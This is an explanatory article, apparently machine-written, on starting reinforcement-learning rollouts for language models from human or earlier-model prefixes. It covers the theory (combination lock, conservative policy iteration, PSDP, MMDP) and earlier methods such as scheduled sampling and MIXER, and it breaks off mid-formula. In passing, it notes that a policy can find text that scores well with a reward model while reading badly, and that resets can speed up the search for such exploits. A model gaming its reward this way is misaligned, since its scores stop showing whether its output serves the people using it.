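# Resetting to dataset prefixes in reinforcement learning for language models

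## What does it mean to reset a language model to the middle of a text?

Resetting to dataset prefixes is a technique for training language models by reinforcement learning. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. It generates text by sampling one token at a time from these probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model generates a response, some procedure scores it, and an update makes the choices that led to high scores more probable. Usually, each attempt starts from the prompt alone, such as a forum post that needs a summary. With a dataset reset, the attempt starts from the prompt plus a prefix, which is the first part of an existing response, such as a summary written by a person or a correct solution from an earlier run.

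Resetting is attractive because search is the part of reinforcement learning that takes the most compute. A model that has to find a good 500-token answer on its own may fail for a very long time. Starting it at token 400 of a good answer leaves it much less to find.

### Writing as a chain of decisions

Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, set out the usual formal picture, a Markov decision process in which every token counts as one decision. The state $s_h$ is the prompt $x$ together with the tokens written so far:

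$$s_h = (x, a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{h-1})$$

The action $a_h$ is the next token, which comes from a fixed vocabulary. The transition only appends that token to the state. The horizon $H$ is the maximum number of tokens in an attempt. The policy $\pi$ is the language model, which maps a state to probabilities for the next action. A rollout is the text the policy generates from some starting state to the end.

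Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, define the reward as zero at every step until the model emits the token that ends the response. The whole response $y$ then receives its score $R(x, y)$. A 400-token solution therefore receives a single score, and the learning algorithm has to infer from many such scores which tokens deserved the credit.

Resets depend on the transition being deterministic and the state being a list of tokens. The same state and the same token always lead to the same next state, so all the randomness comes from the policy's choices. Anyone can save the list of tokens to a file, copy it or edit it.

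Some researchers instead treat the entire response as one action. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on stable reinforcement learning for language models, describes this second convention, in which the episode ends after a single step. A response then has no intermediate state to return to, so resetting to the middle of a text assumes the token-level convention.

### What a reset costs

A reset picks a state $s_h$ and starts a new rollout from it. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) explains that for a language model, this means feeding it the prompt and a partial sentence and letting it continue. The paper says this ability "comes for free" with generative models.

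Resetting a language model to the middle of a text is faster than having it generate the text up to that point, because the model can read the prefix in parallel. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains that in *prefill* the model reads all the given text in one parallel pass, while in *decode* it writes one token at a time and runs the full network once for each. A prefix can go through prefill. In one interval measured in *PEARL* (2026), a study of training systems for agents that use tools, prefill handled 96.68% of the tokens in 26.48% of the time. Decoding the other 3.32% took the remaining 73.52% of the time, making it about 80 times slower per token. The ratio will differ for other workloads, but *TAILROLL* (2026), another systems paper, also found prefill more efficient per token. Its system uses this difference when it moves a half-finished response to another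 machine, which can rebuild the model's internal state from the tokens alone.

Even a crude implementation of resetting takes no more compute than generating from the bare prompt. The 2024 code by Chang and colleagues skips the parallel pass over the prefix. It runs ordinary generation and, at each prefix position, sets the score of every token except the stored one to minus infinity, so the stored token is always sampled.

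A physical robot is harder to reset than a language model. In a simulator, software can restore the scene, but in a real room a person has to put the objects back. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator to measure what happens when resets become scarce. It trained OpenVLA, a pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements, on tasks of the form "put this object on that dish". OpenVLA reached 65% success when the scene was reset for every task, 37% when it was reset every four tasks, and 0% when it was reset every 32. Between resets the objects drifted apart and eventually out of the arm's reach, after which no attempt could earn a reward. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) timed a small physical arm whose attempts took 18 to 48 seconds each. The arm could return itself to its home pose in about five seconds, but a cube it had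 knocked out of reach stayed there until somebody picked it up.

A dataset reset is harder than a reset to an ordinary starting arrangement because it requires restoring an arbitrary intermediate state, such as a cube in mid-air inside a half-closed gripper. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) proposed a "vine" procedure that generates trajectories, picks states along them, and branches new rollouts from each of those states. The procedure therefore only works in systems that can be reset to any state. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) notes that few reinforcement learning environments allow this, and that Gym, a widely used toolkit, only offers a return to the initial state. Language is an exception, as are chess and Go.

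A language model can be reset exactly as long as the text is the whole state. A coding agent also edits files and runs programs, and pasting its transcript back into the model does not restore the files. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, restore the code and tool outputs by running the agent's saved actions again, step by step. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) states the general condition that the recorded text must determine the probabilities of everything that follows. If anything outside the record also affects what happens next, an exact reset is no longer guaranteed.

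A smaller problem is that re-feeding a prefix gives slightly different token probabilities from those the model had while first writing it, because rounding in the network's arithmetic depends on how the software batches and splits the work. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, took tokens where the model had been close to undecided and estimated how much each contributed to a correct answer. Re-feeding changed the sign of the estimate (most often to or from zero) 14 to 28 percentage points more often than simply repeating the measurement did. The errors averaged roughly zero and disappeared with arithmetic routines that keep the order of operations fixed. Training averages over many rollouts, so the errors should have little effect on it. The problem doesn't arise with human-written prefixes, because there is no original internal state to reproduce.

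### The training methods that resets plug into

Before any reinforcement learning, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given example responses. For a reference response $y^*$ the loss is

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

In teacher forcing, the model conditions at every position on the correct preceding tokens, even if it would have written something else. One can see this as an extreme kind of reset that returns the model to a human-written state at every token and lets it take a single step. In use, the model has to condition on its own text. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) discusses this mismatch, usually called exposure bias. How much harm it does is an empirical question. Standard reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch by training on-policy, that is, on text from the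 current model. Text from any other source, including an older version of the same model, is off-policy.

The score can come from several places. In preference training, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a number $r$ that predicts their choices. The common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer $y^1$ to $y^0$ with probability

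$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y^1) - r(y^0))}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that scores one point higher than another has about a 73% chance. For mathematics and code, an automatic check can replace the reward model, giving 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers call this a verifiable reward.

A reward model is a guess fitted to a limited sample of text, and a policy that wanders far from that sample can find responses that score well and read badly. Hence the KL penalty. The policy maximizes

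$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the second term grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the price.

To climb this objective, policy gradient methods sample rollouts and adjust the network's parameters in the direction

$$\sum_t A(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

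The advantage $A$ measures how much better a token turned out than the policy's average choice from the same state. Positive advantages raise a token's probability and negative ones lower it. The popular algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate $A$. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a separate value network to predict the expected reward from each state. It also clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, typically at 20% above or below 1, which removes the incentive to move the probability further on one batch. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no value network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward (the original version also divides by the group's standard deviation). If one of four responses is correct (reward 1) and the others are wrong (reward 0), the correct one has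 an advantage of 0.75 before any division and the others have −0.25.

If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the batch. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the reason training stalls on hard problems. Resets are most obviously useful here, because a model that starts from a good prefix may sometimes finish correctly.

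Inverse reinforcement learning has neither comparisons nor an answer key, only demonstrations by an expert. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as a game between a policy $\pi$ and a reward function $f$:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{f} \; J(\pi_E, f) - J(\pi, f)$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert and $J$ is a policy's expected total reward. An outer loop repeatedly adjusts $f$ to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and an inner loop trains the policy by reinforcement learning on each new $f$. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore repeats the policy search at every outer step, whereas preference training usually fits its reward model once and searches once. A more efficient search would help at every one of those steps. Swamy and colleagues propose to make the search more efficient by starting the learner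 in states that the expert visited.

### One attempt, from cut to update

This example starts with a forum post and a 30-token summary that a person wrote for it. Its length limit of 53 tokens and KL coefficient of 0.05 come from the 2024 experiments by Chang and colleagues, but its scores are invented.

The code draws a prefix length at random, here from 1 to 29 tokens with equal probability. If it draws 12, the starting state is the post plus the human's first 12 tokens. The model does not see the other 18 tokens in this attempt. It writes its own continuation of up to 41 tokens, the most the length limit allows.

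The reward model scores the complete summary, including both the human-written opening and the model-written ending, at 1.4. Suppose the log-probabilities of the new tokens add up to 4 more under the current policy than under the reference model. The KL penalty subtracts 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, which leaves 1.2. If the value network had predicted 0.9 at the point of the cut, the result is 0.3 higher than predicted, and the update will on balance make the ending's tokens more probable.

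The update has to leave the 12 human tokens alone. The procedure for this is gradient masking: set the loss to zero at every prefix position. Zhu and colleagues, who apply it to prefixes from the model's own earlier attempts, write the masked loss schematically as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i A_i \sum_{t \ge t_{\text{cont}}} \log \pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

where $i$ runs over the rollouts in a group and $t_{\text{cont}}$ is the position of the first newly generated token, the 13th in this example. The prefix still shapes the result, because every new token conditions on it. Without the mask, the opening would take the credit or the blame for an ending that somebody else wrote: a clumsy finish would push down the probability of twelve perfectly good human tokens. Setlur and colleagues give a further reason to mask. Their prefixes contain tokens that the current model would almost never choose,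 and policy gradients on such tokens make training unstable.

So the attempt trains the model to finish a summary that somebody else began. It does not directly reward a good beginning, although the update changes weights that the model also uses to write beginnings. Other attempts may start earlier in the summary or from the prompt alone.

The central question about dataset resets is whether starting from good intermediate states reduces exploration, meaning the number of attempts a model makes before it produces text worth rewarding. Swamy and colleagues proved that in the worst case the reduction can be exponential in the horizon, which here is the length of the text in tokens. A language model just after SFT may be far from the worst case, though, and once training ends it has to write the prefix itself.

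## What savings does the theory of expert resets promise?

A simple example is a lock that takes 20 presses in a row, each on one of two buttons. Only one sequence opens it and earns a reward of 1. Every other sequence earns nothing and gives no hint of where the mistake was. Opening the lock by pressing at random takes $2^{20}$ attempts on average, or about a million.

If the learner instead starts with the first 19 presses already made correctly, only one press remains, and random guessing finds it in two attempts on average. Next, the learner starts with 18 correct presses, guesses the 19th and then makes the last press, which it already knows. This again takes two attempts on average. Working back to the beginning this way takes about 40 attempts, or 420 presses instead of some 21 million.

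This is the combination lock, a standard example that *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces back at least to Koenig and Simmons. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) tested a version in which the wrong action makes the agent fall off a cliff. Training time grew exponentially with the length of the walk when every attempt began at the start, but only quadratically when attempts began at states from a successful demonstration and the starting point moved gradually backwards. The same method learned Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. The agent scored 74,500, slightly more than the 71,500 scored in its only demonstration.

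Resets save attempts because the number needed for each press is added instead of multiplied. Without resets, all 20 guesses have to be right in the same attempt, so the number of attempts grows as 2 × 2 × 2 and so on. With resets, the learner can test each press alone, because everything before it is given and everything after it is already learned. The total is then 2 + 2 + 2 and so on.

Someone has to supply those correct states. Anyone who knows the first 19 presses knows nearly the whole answer, so the learner could just copy it. The same is true of text. Resets are therefore worth considering only where copying falls short, and a later example shows such a case.

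The figure of a million attempts also depends on the learner being unable to tell which press was wrong. In the textbook version of the lock, a wrong press leads visibly to a dead end. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that an algorithm that seeks out untested actions can solve this version without resets, in a number of attempts polynomial in the horizon. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) explains that this approach fails when every state looks new, because the learner cannot tell where it went wrong. Text resembles this harder version, since every new prefix is a new state and the score comes only at the end.

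Finally, how much a reset can save depends on how unlikely the policy is to succeed from the start. The learner in the example guesses blindly. A policy that already picks the right button nine times out of ten opens the 20-position lock in about 12% of attempts, so it finds the reward after roughly eight attempts. Working backwards would take about 22, since it needs a success at each position. But at the same accuracy, a lock with 500 positions would take about $10^{23}$ attempts from the start.

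### How well do the starting states have to fit?

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, generalized this intuition. They assume that the learner can draw starting states from a reset distribution $\mu$. Their motivating example is a chain of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A random policy needs on the order of $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal. Until then, any sensible estimate of the policy gradient is zero, much as GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of answers that are all wrong.

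Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, repeats four steps:

1. Start from states drawn from $\mu$ and look for a policy $\pi'$ whose actions have a high average advantage over those of the current policy $\pi$.
2. Estimate that average with new rollouts.
3. Stop if it is too small to matter.
4. Otherwise mix a little of the new policy into the old one, $\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\pi + \alpha\pi'$, and go back to the first step.

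The mixing weight $\alpha$ is small because $\pi'$ only has to be better on average. It may be worse in some states, and switching to it completely would also change which states the policy visits. With high probability, every update raises the expected reward starting from $\mu$, and the algorithm stops after at most $72R^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, where $R$ is the largest possible reward and $\varepsilon$ is the precision of the search for $\pi'$. For $R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 7,200 rounds, regardless of the number of states.

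How good is the policy at that point? Suppose that no change of actions would gain more than $\varepsilon$ on average over the states that the policy visits from $\mu$. Kakade and Langford then bound its shortfall against an optimal policy $\pi^*$, measured from the ordinary start:

$$\eta(\pi^*) - \eta(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \frac{d_{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

Here $\eta$ is expected reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the horizon. The last factor is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the optimal policy visits a state, $d_{\pi^*}(s)$, to how often resets start there. If the optimal policy spends 10% of its time in a state that makes up 1% of the resets, the factor is at least 10. If resets never start in a state that the optimal policy needs, the factor is infinite and the bound provides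 no guarantee.

In the lock, resets spread evenly over the correct states give a ratio of 1. Without resets, the learner practises only in states it reaches itself. A random policy reaches the last correct state on average once in $2^{19}$ attempts and a good policy reaches it every time, so the corresponding ratio is above 500,000.

The limit on the number of rounds does not depend on $\mu$, so with badly chosen resets the algorithm still finishes within that limit but may return a poor policy. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing $\mu$ using prior knowledge of which states an optimal policy tends to visit. A collection of good human-written answers provides such knowledge. The same coverage condition matters when software cannot restore a state directly. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a second policy, the guide, takes the first actions, and simple exploration then needs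 polynomially many samples, provided that the guide covers the important states.

### Policy search from the last step to the first

A year later, *Policy search by dynamic programming* (Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues, 2003) turned the backward procedure from the lock into a general algorithm, usually called PSDP. For each time step $t$, PSDP needs a separate distribution of starting states $\mu_t$ and builds a separate policy.

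PSDP begins at the last step. It draws states from that step's distribution and picks the available policy with the highest average reward there. Then it moves one step earlier and draws new states. From each state, it tries the possible actions and lets the policy it has already learned finish the attempt. Choosing the policy for this step is then an ordinary classification problem, in which each state is an input and its label is the best action, weighted by how much better that action did than the others. PSDP repeats this until it reaches the first step.

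The guarantee compares the result with any reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that the class can express:

$$V(\pi) \;\ge\; V(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - H\varepsilon - H\,d(\mu, \mu_{\text{ref}})$$

$V$ is the value of a whole attempt, scaled between 0 and 1. $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed in each classification problem. $d$ is the difference between the starting states and the states that the reference policy visits, averaged over steps. $d$ is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they do not overlap.

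This is a demanding condition for long texts. An average difference of 0.05 over 20 steps, or 0.002 over 500 steps, makes the last term 1, and the guarantee is then empty. Bagnell and colleagues note that this dependence cannot be improved in the worst case. In their own experiments, however, the learner did not need a very good source of resets to benefit. For a simulated two-legged robot, they took the starting states from a simpler policy search, and the PSDP policy then walked at 31% less cost per step than the policy from that search.

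Some of the problems that PSDP handles are NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method for them and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Bagnell and colleagues explain that PSDP can still be efficient on these problems because it receives a good state distribution as an input. Finding that distribution is the hard part, and the theory assumes that somebody has already done it.

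### The exponential gap in imitation

In inverse reinforcement learning, the expert's demonstrations supply that state distribution. Swamy and colleagues observed that standard algorithms use these demonstrations to estimate the reward but ignore them while searching for a policy.

The lower bound uses a tree in which each state offers $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, each action leads to a new branch, and the learner reaches one of $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ leaves after $H$ steps. The expert always goes left. Each candidate reward function gives one point at a single leaf and zero elsewhere. In every round of the outer loop, the learner has to search for the leaf that currently has the reward, so getting within half of the optimal value can take on the order of $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ interactions. Text generation has the same tree structure, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the tree has more than $10^{14}$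 leaves after three tokens.

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes why this search is wasteful. The learner is competing against every possible policy, including those that seek a point on some spurious leaf, but to match the expert it only has to compete with policies that visit roughly the states the expert visits.

Resets to expert states restrict the search in this way. Swamy and colleagues adapted PSDP into Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP). At each step, from the last to the first, MMDP draws an expert state, takes a random action and lets the policies it has already learned finish. It then picks the policy for that step that does best against the least favourable reward function in the class. The number of interactions per step is at most on the order of

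$$\log\!\left(\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}\right)\frac{H^3|\mathcal{A}|^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal{F}|$ count the candidate policies and reward functions, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. Over all $H$ steps, the cost is polynomial in the horizon.

A polynomial number of interactions can still be large. For the 20-press lock with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 64 million interactions, leaving out the constant and the logarithm, which is more than blind search needs. The opening example needs only 40 attempts because its reward has no noise. At 100 presses the formula gives $4 \times 10^{10}$, against about $10^{30}$ for blind search, so the advantage appears only at long horizons. For a 50,000-token vocabulary, the factor $|\mathcal{A}|^2$ would be 2.5 billion. This factor appears because MMDP tries actions uniformly at random, which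 nobody does with a language model.

A separate policy for each step would also be impractical for a text of several hundred tokens, so the same paper includes a second method, No-Regret Moment Matching, that trains a single policy. It picks a time step at random, resets to an expert state from that step, takes a random action and lets the latest policy finish. This is closer to how one would train a language model, and the work it requires per round has the same polynomial bound.

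A more recent paper, *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026), studies language models directly. It keeps the reward, the KL-penalized objective and the policy class the same, and varies only whether the learner may start rollouts from chosen prefixes or must start every rollout at the prompt. In the paper's construction, the problem is polynomial if the learner can choose prefixes and exponentially hard if it can't.

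### What the speed costs

Swamy and colleagues proved that with expert resets, an average training error of $\bar\varepsilon$ per step guarantees only

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \bar\varepsilon H^2$$

They also proved a matching lower bound, so no better analysis can remove the gap's quadratic growth with the horizon. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may need exponential search, but its gap grows only linearly.

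The lower bound comes from an example in which a policy walks along a cliff for 100 steps. The policy errs with probability 0.1 at the first step and never afterwards. An error sends it over the edge, where it loses one point per step for the rest of the attempt, so in use it loses about 10 points out of 100 on average. During training with resets, however, 99 of the 100 starting steps come after the step where it can err, so its average training error is 0.1 divided by 100, or 0.001.

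The same policy would have shown an error of 0.1 if every training attempt had begun at the ordinary start. The resets make its training error a much weaker indication of how it will do in use, though they do not make the policy itself worse, because most of the practice skips the beginning. A language model that has mainly practised finishing other people's texts could have this problem with its own first sentences. Swamy and colleagues' practical algorithm, FILTER, mixes expert resets with ordinary starts for this reason.

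### Why not just copy the expert?

Behavioural cloning, which amounts to SFT in a language model, also has a worst-case gap that grows with $H^2$, but it needs no rollouts or reward. If the guarantees look alike, the extra work of resetting needs a justification.

Swamy and colleagues give an example with a grid of three rows. At every step the learner can move up, move down or stay in its row, and it earns a point if it is in one of the top two rows. The expert always stays in the middle row. Suppose the learner has a flaw that training has not removed. It moves down with probability 0.1 at the second step, then stays in its row.

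At the first step, behavioural cloning copies the expert and stays in the middle. One time in ten, the learner then drops into the bottom row and stays there, so the average loss over 100 steps is 9.9 points. MMDP chooses the first action by running the later policies, including their flaw, and observing the results. From the top row, the mistaken move down only leads to the middle, where the learner still earns reward. MMDP therefore learns to go up first and loses no points, even though the expert never did this.

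Resets have an advantage over copying because the learner finds out which of its own mistakes lose a lot of reward and can avoid them. This advantage depends on having a safe alternative. The cliff has no safe row, so both methods can lose $\bar\varepsilon H^2$ there. The advantage also depends on the reward being the same for the top two rows. If the reward required staying in the middle row, going up would be an error.

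### Covering the expert's states and matching them

PSDP's guarantee needs starting states that closely match the states the reference policy visits. With real datasets, one can usually only hope that the starting states include them, along with many others. The early theorems left open whether it is then enough for the policy class to contain an optimal policy.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed that PSDP can fail when the reset states include more than the expert's states, even in a problem with two steps. In their example, the resets include a state that the learner can never reach from the real start. At the second step, two candidate policies have almost the same average over the reset states, so sampling noise can easily make PSDP choose the wrong one. PSDP then fits the first step to that choice, and the finished policy is far from optimal. This cannot happen when the reset states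 match the expert's exactly, because the expert's own action is always among the options and PSDP judges each option only on states that the expert visits. With extra states, a limited policy may do worse on the important states in order to do well on the others.

The classical remedy is to assume policy completeness. For any policy in the class, however flawed, the class must also contain one that takes the best action in every state, assuming the original policy chooses every later action. If the class is complete and coverage is good, PSDP needs only polynomially many samples.

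*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (Li, 2026) proved that a better algorithm cannot, in general, make up for the missing condition. In Li's construction, the class contains the optimal policy, and no policy visits any state more than four times as often as the resets do. Any deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from the class still needs a number of attempts exponential in the horizon. Working backwards fails because starts in the second half reveal nothing about the right ending, and starts in the first half give a distinctive reward only if the whole ending is already right. If the resets also cover every state that a single action can lead to from anywhere, the number of attempts is still exponential, but the exponent shrinks from the horizon to its square root, for example from 400 to 20.

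Sometimes the learner cannot represent the expert. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) give the example of a humanoid robot that can complete a backflip from the halfway point but cannot get to that point, so practice from there is wasted. They prove that the error from such a mismatch grows only linearly with the horizon, assuming a version of policy completeness that holds for every candidate reward. They also argue for adding starting states from weaker policies that the learner could follow. A small language model that continues a proof by a much stronger author may likewise be unable to reach its starting point on its own.

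### Conditions to check

The experiments on language models rarely meet the assumptions of these theorems exactly. Four conditions are worth checking in each case.

1. **Coverage.** The states that a good policy needs must appear among the resets, and not too rarely. A dataset with one reference answer per prompt contains one route out of many, so the theory offers a comparison with the author of that answer and not with the best possible answer. Swamy and colleagues also assume access to the expert's full state distribution, of which any real dataset is a finite sample.

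2. **A policy class that can represent the expert.** The network has to be able to write the prefix itself and to continue it as the expert would. If the resets contain much besides the expert's states, the polynomial guarantee for PSDP also needs completeness.

3. **A fixed and correct reward.** PSDP freezes each ending before it learns the step before, and if the reward changes in between, the frozen ending may no longer be the right one. MMDP allows for an unknown reward, but only if the true one is among its candidates. With a faulty reward model, resets can speed up the search for text that exploits the fault.

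4. **Resets at every step.** The learner has to search any stretch between two starting points in the ordinary way. With one reset halfway through the 20-press lock, it needs $2^{10} + 2^{10} = 2{,}048$ attempts, and with a starting point every five presses it needs 128. The bare prompt has to be one of the starting points, because the finished model will always begin there.

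## How were human-written prefixes mixed with reinforcement learning before large language models?

In 2015, text generators were usually small recurrent networks, which process one word at a time and keep a running summary of the text so far. Researchers trained them by teacher forcing to write captions, headlines and translations, then evaluated whole sentences with automatic scores such as BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr, which give partial credit for words and phrases shared with human references. Besides exposure bias, this created a second mismatch, because the training loss was computed on single words rather than on the whole sentences being evaluated. Attempts to fix these mismatches produced the first training methods that start a neural text generator from a human-written opening and reward what it writes next.

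### Scheduled sampling

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio et al., 2015) trains a model to predict a human sentence word by word, but replaces some of the preceding words with the model's own so that it practises on its own mistakes. Before each prediction, the model receives the true previous word with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise a word sampled from its own predictions. An untrained model's words are noise, so $\epsilon$ starts high and falls during training. There is no reward, and the word to predict is always the next one in the human sentence.

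On MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with five human captions each, scheduled sampling raised BLEU from 28.8 to 30.6 and contributed to the winning entry in the 2015 MSCOCO captioning contest. Feeding the model only its own words from the start of training gave a BLEU of 11.2. In speech recognition, where the network labels each short slice of audio, the teacher-forced model mislabelled 15% of slices when it received the true previous labels and 46% when it received its own. Scheduled sampling reduced the second figure to as little as 34.5%.

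The weakness is that the target doesn't depend on what the model has just written. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the human sentence "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the fifth word of the reference is still "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" twice in a row.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that this is more than an occasional nuisance. He considered sequences of two symbols. Suppose the data contain only "New York" and "Los Angeles", equally often. The current example is "Los Angeles", but the coin has replaced the first word with the model's own, which happens to be "New". The target is still "Angeles". Since the model's first word has nothing to do with the example, "York" and "Angeles" follow it equally often. If the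 model has learned the right frequencies for first words, its loss is lowest when it predicts the second word with probability

$$Q(x_2 \mid x_1) = \epsilon\, P(x_2 \mid x_1) + (1-\epsilon)\, P(x_2)$$

where $P$ is the true distribution. With $\epsilon = 1$, which is ordinary teacher forcing, the model writes only real cities. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ it writes "New Angeles" or "Los York" a quarter of the time, and with $\epsilon = 0$ half the time. More data will not help, because these errors are what the objective asks for. Statisticians call such an objective inconsistent. At $\epsilon = 0$ the ideal model pays no attention to the preceding words and merely counts its position in the sentence.

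Huszár guessed that the inconsistent method won the contest because nobody had trained the model to convergence, and a lucky combination of early stopping, model structure and schedule had improved it. The speech experiments fit his analysis fairly well. Models trained with sampling peaked after about nine epochs (passes through the data) and then got worse, which Bengio and colleagues attributed to gradients that ignored the sampling step. They also concluded that the model fed only its own labels had learned to ignore them and rely on the audio. This did little harm in speech recognition, where the audio nearly determines the answer. The same training failed badly in captioning, where each word depends much more on the words before it.

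Researchers kept using scheduled sampling anyway, but sparingly. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) and *Attend More Times for Image Captioning* (2018) both raised the share of model words during training but stopped at 25%. In the two-city example, that share would still leave one name in eight wrong.

### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues wanted to train directly on the sentence score with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method. But with 10,000 words to choose from, there are $10^{40}$ possible ten-word headlines, and a randomly initialized network has almost no chance of writing a good one. They never got REINFORCE to converge from a random start in a reasonable time.

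Their solution, Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce (MIXER), begins with teacher forcing and hands the sentence over to reinforcement learning from the end. For headlines of up to 15 words, the best settings were:

1. Train on complete human headlines by teacher forcing for 20 epochs.
2. Feed in the first 13 human words, still training on them by teacher forcing. Let the model write the last two, score the whole headline, and apply REINFORCE to those two words. Continue for five epochs.
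3. Shorten the human part by two words and train for another five epochs. Repeat until reinforcement learning covers the whole headline.

If the human part has $s$ words, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t \le s} \log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t > s} (R - b_t)\, \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The first sum is the SFT loss on the human opening. In the second, $R$ is the score of the complete sentence, $a_t$ is a word the model sampled in state $s_t$, and the baseline $b_t$ is the score predicted from the network's internal state.

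This resembles the backward solution of the combination lock, but MIXER, unlike PSDP, trains one network throughout, and that network is no longer guessing at random when reinforcement learning begins. Ranzato and colleagues report that a good language model on one of their datasets had a perplexity of 50, meaning that it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words, compared with roughly 10,000 for a random network. At 50 choices per word, producing one particular ten-word headline takes around $10^{17}$ attempts instead of $10^{40}$. That is still far too many, but BLEU and ROUGE, unlike the lock, also reward headlines that come close.

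Ranzato and colleagues compared MIXER with teacher forcing and with scheduled sampling, which they call Data as Demonstrator. All models picked the most probable word at each step:

| Task | Score | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline writing | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captioning | BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

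MIXER scored highest on all three tasks, but in translation, scheduled sampling achieved four fifths of MIXER's gain without using a reward. Some of the improvement was also specific to the metric used in training. Headline-generation models trained on ROUGE had a BLEU of 5.80, below the 8.16 from teacher forcing. Training on BLEU gave better results overall, with a BLEU of 9.32 and a ROUGE of 15.1.

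It is hard to tell how much of this came from the shrinking human opening. Ranzato and colleagues report that training with the mixed loss but without the schedule could not get started from random chance. They also say that the gradual schedule mattered on every task, in contrast to earlier work that simply pretrained a model and then applied reinforcement learning. However, they give no scores for that simpler method.

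### Target, context and curriculum

MIXER uses the human-written opening of a sequence in three ways. The opening is a training target, since the loss raises the probability of its words, and it is also the context that the model has to continue from. It serves as a curriculum too, because it gets shorter during training and leaves the model more to write.

A method can keep any of these roles and drop the others. Masking the gradient on the prefix removes it as a training target but keeps it as context. Choosing the cut point at random from a fixed distribution removes the curriculum. Kakade and Langford's theorem requires only the context, and PSDP adds a backward order, but neither depends on the learner imitating the words that lead to the starting state. If a method that uses all three roles beats its baseline, the improvement could therefore come entirely from extra imitation rather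 than easier search.

*Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks* (Che, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses the same mixture in MaliGAN, a method with no reference-based score. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that estimates the probability $D$ that a text is real. The generator learns to produce text that the discriminator rates as real, much as in inverse reinforcement learning. Che and colleagues found that a generator rewarded directly with $D$ rarely received a positive and stable signal, even after careful pretraining.

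For their mixed training, they clamp the first $N$ words to those of a real sentence and let the generator write several endings. Each ending $j$ gets the weight

$$\frac{r_j}{\sum_k r_k} - b, \qquad r_j = \frac{D_j}{1 - D_j}$$

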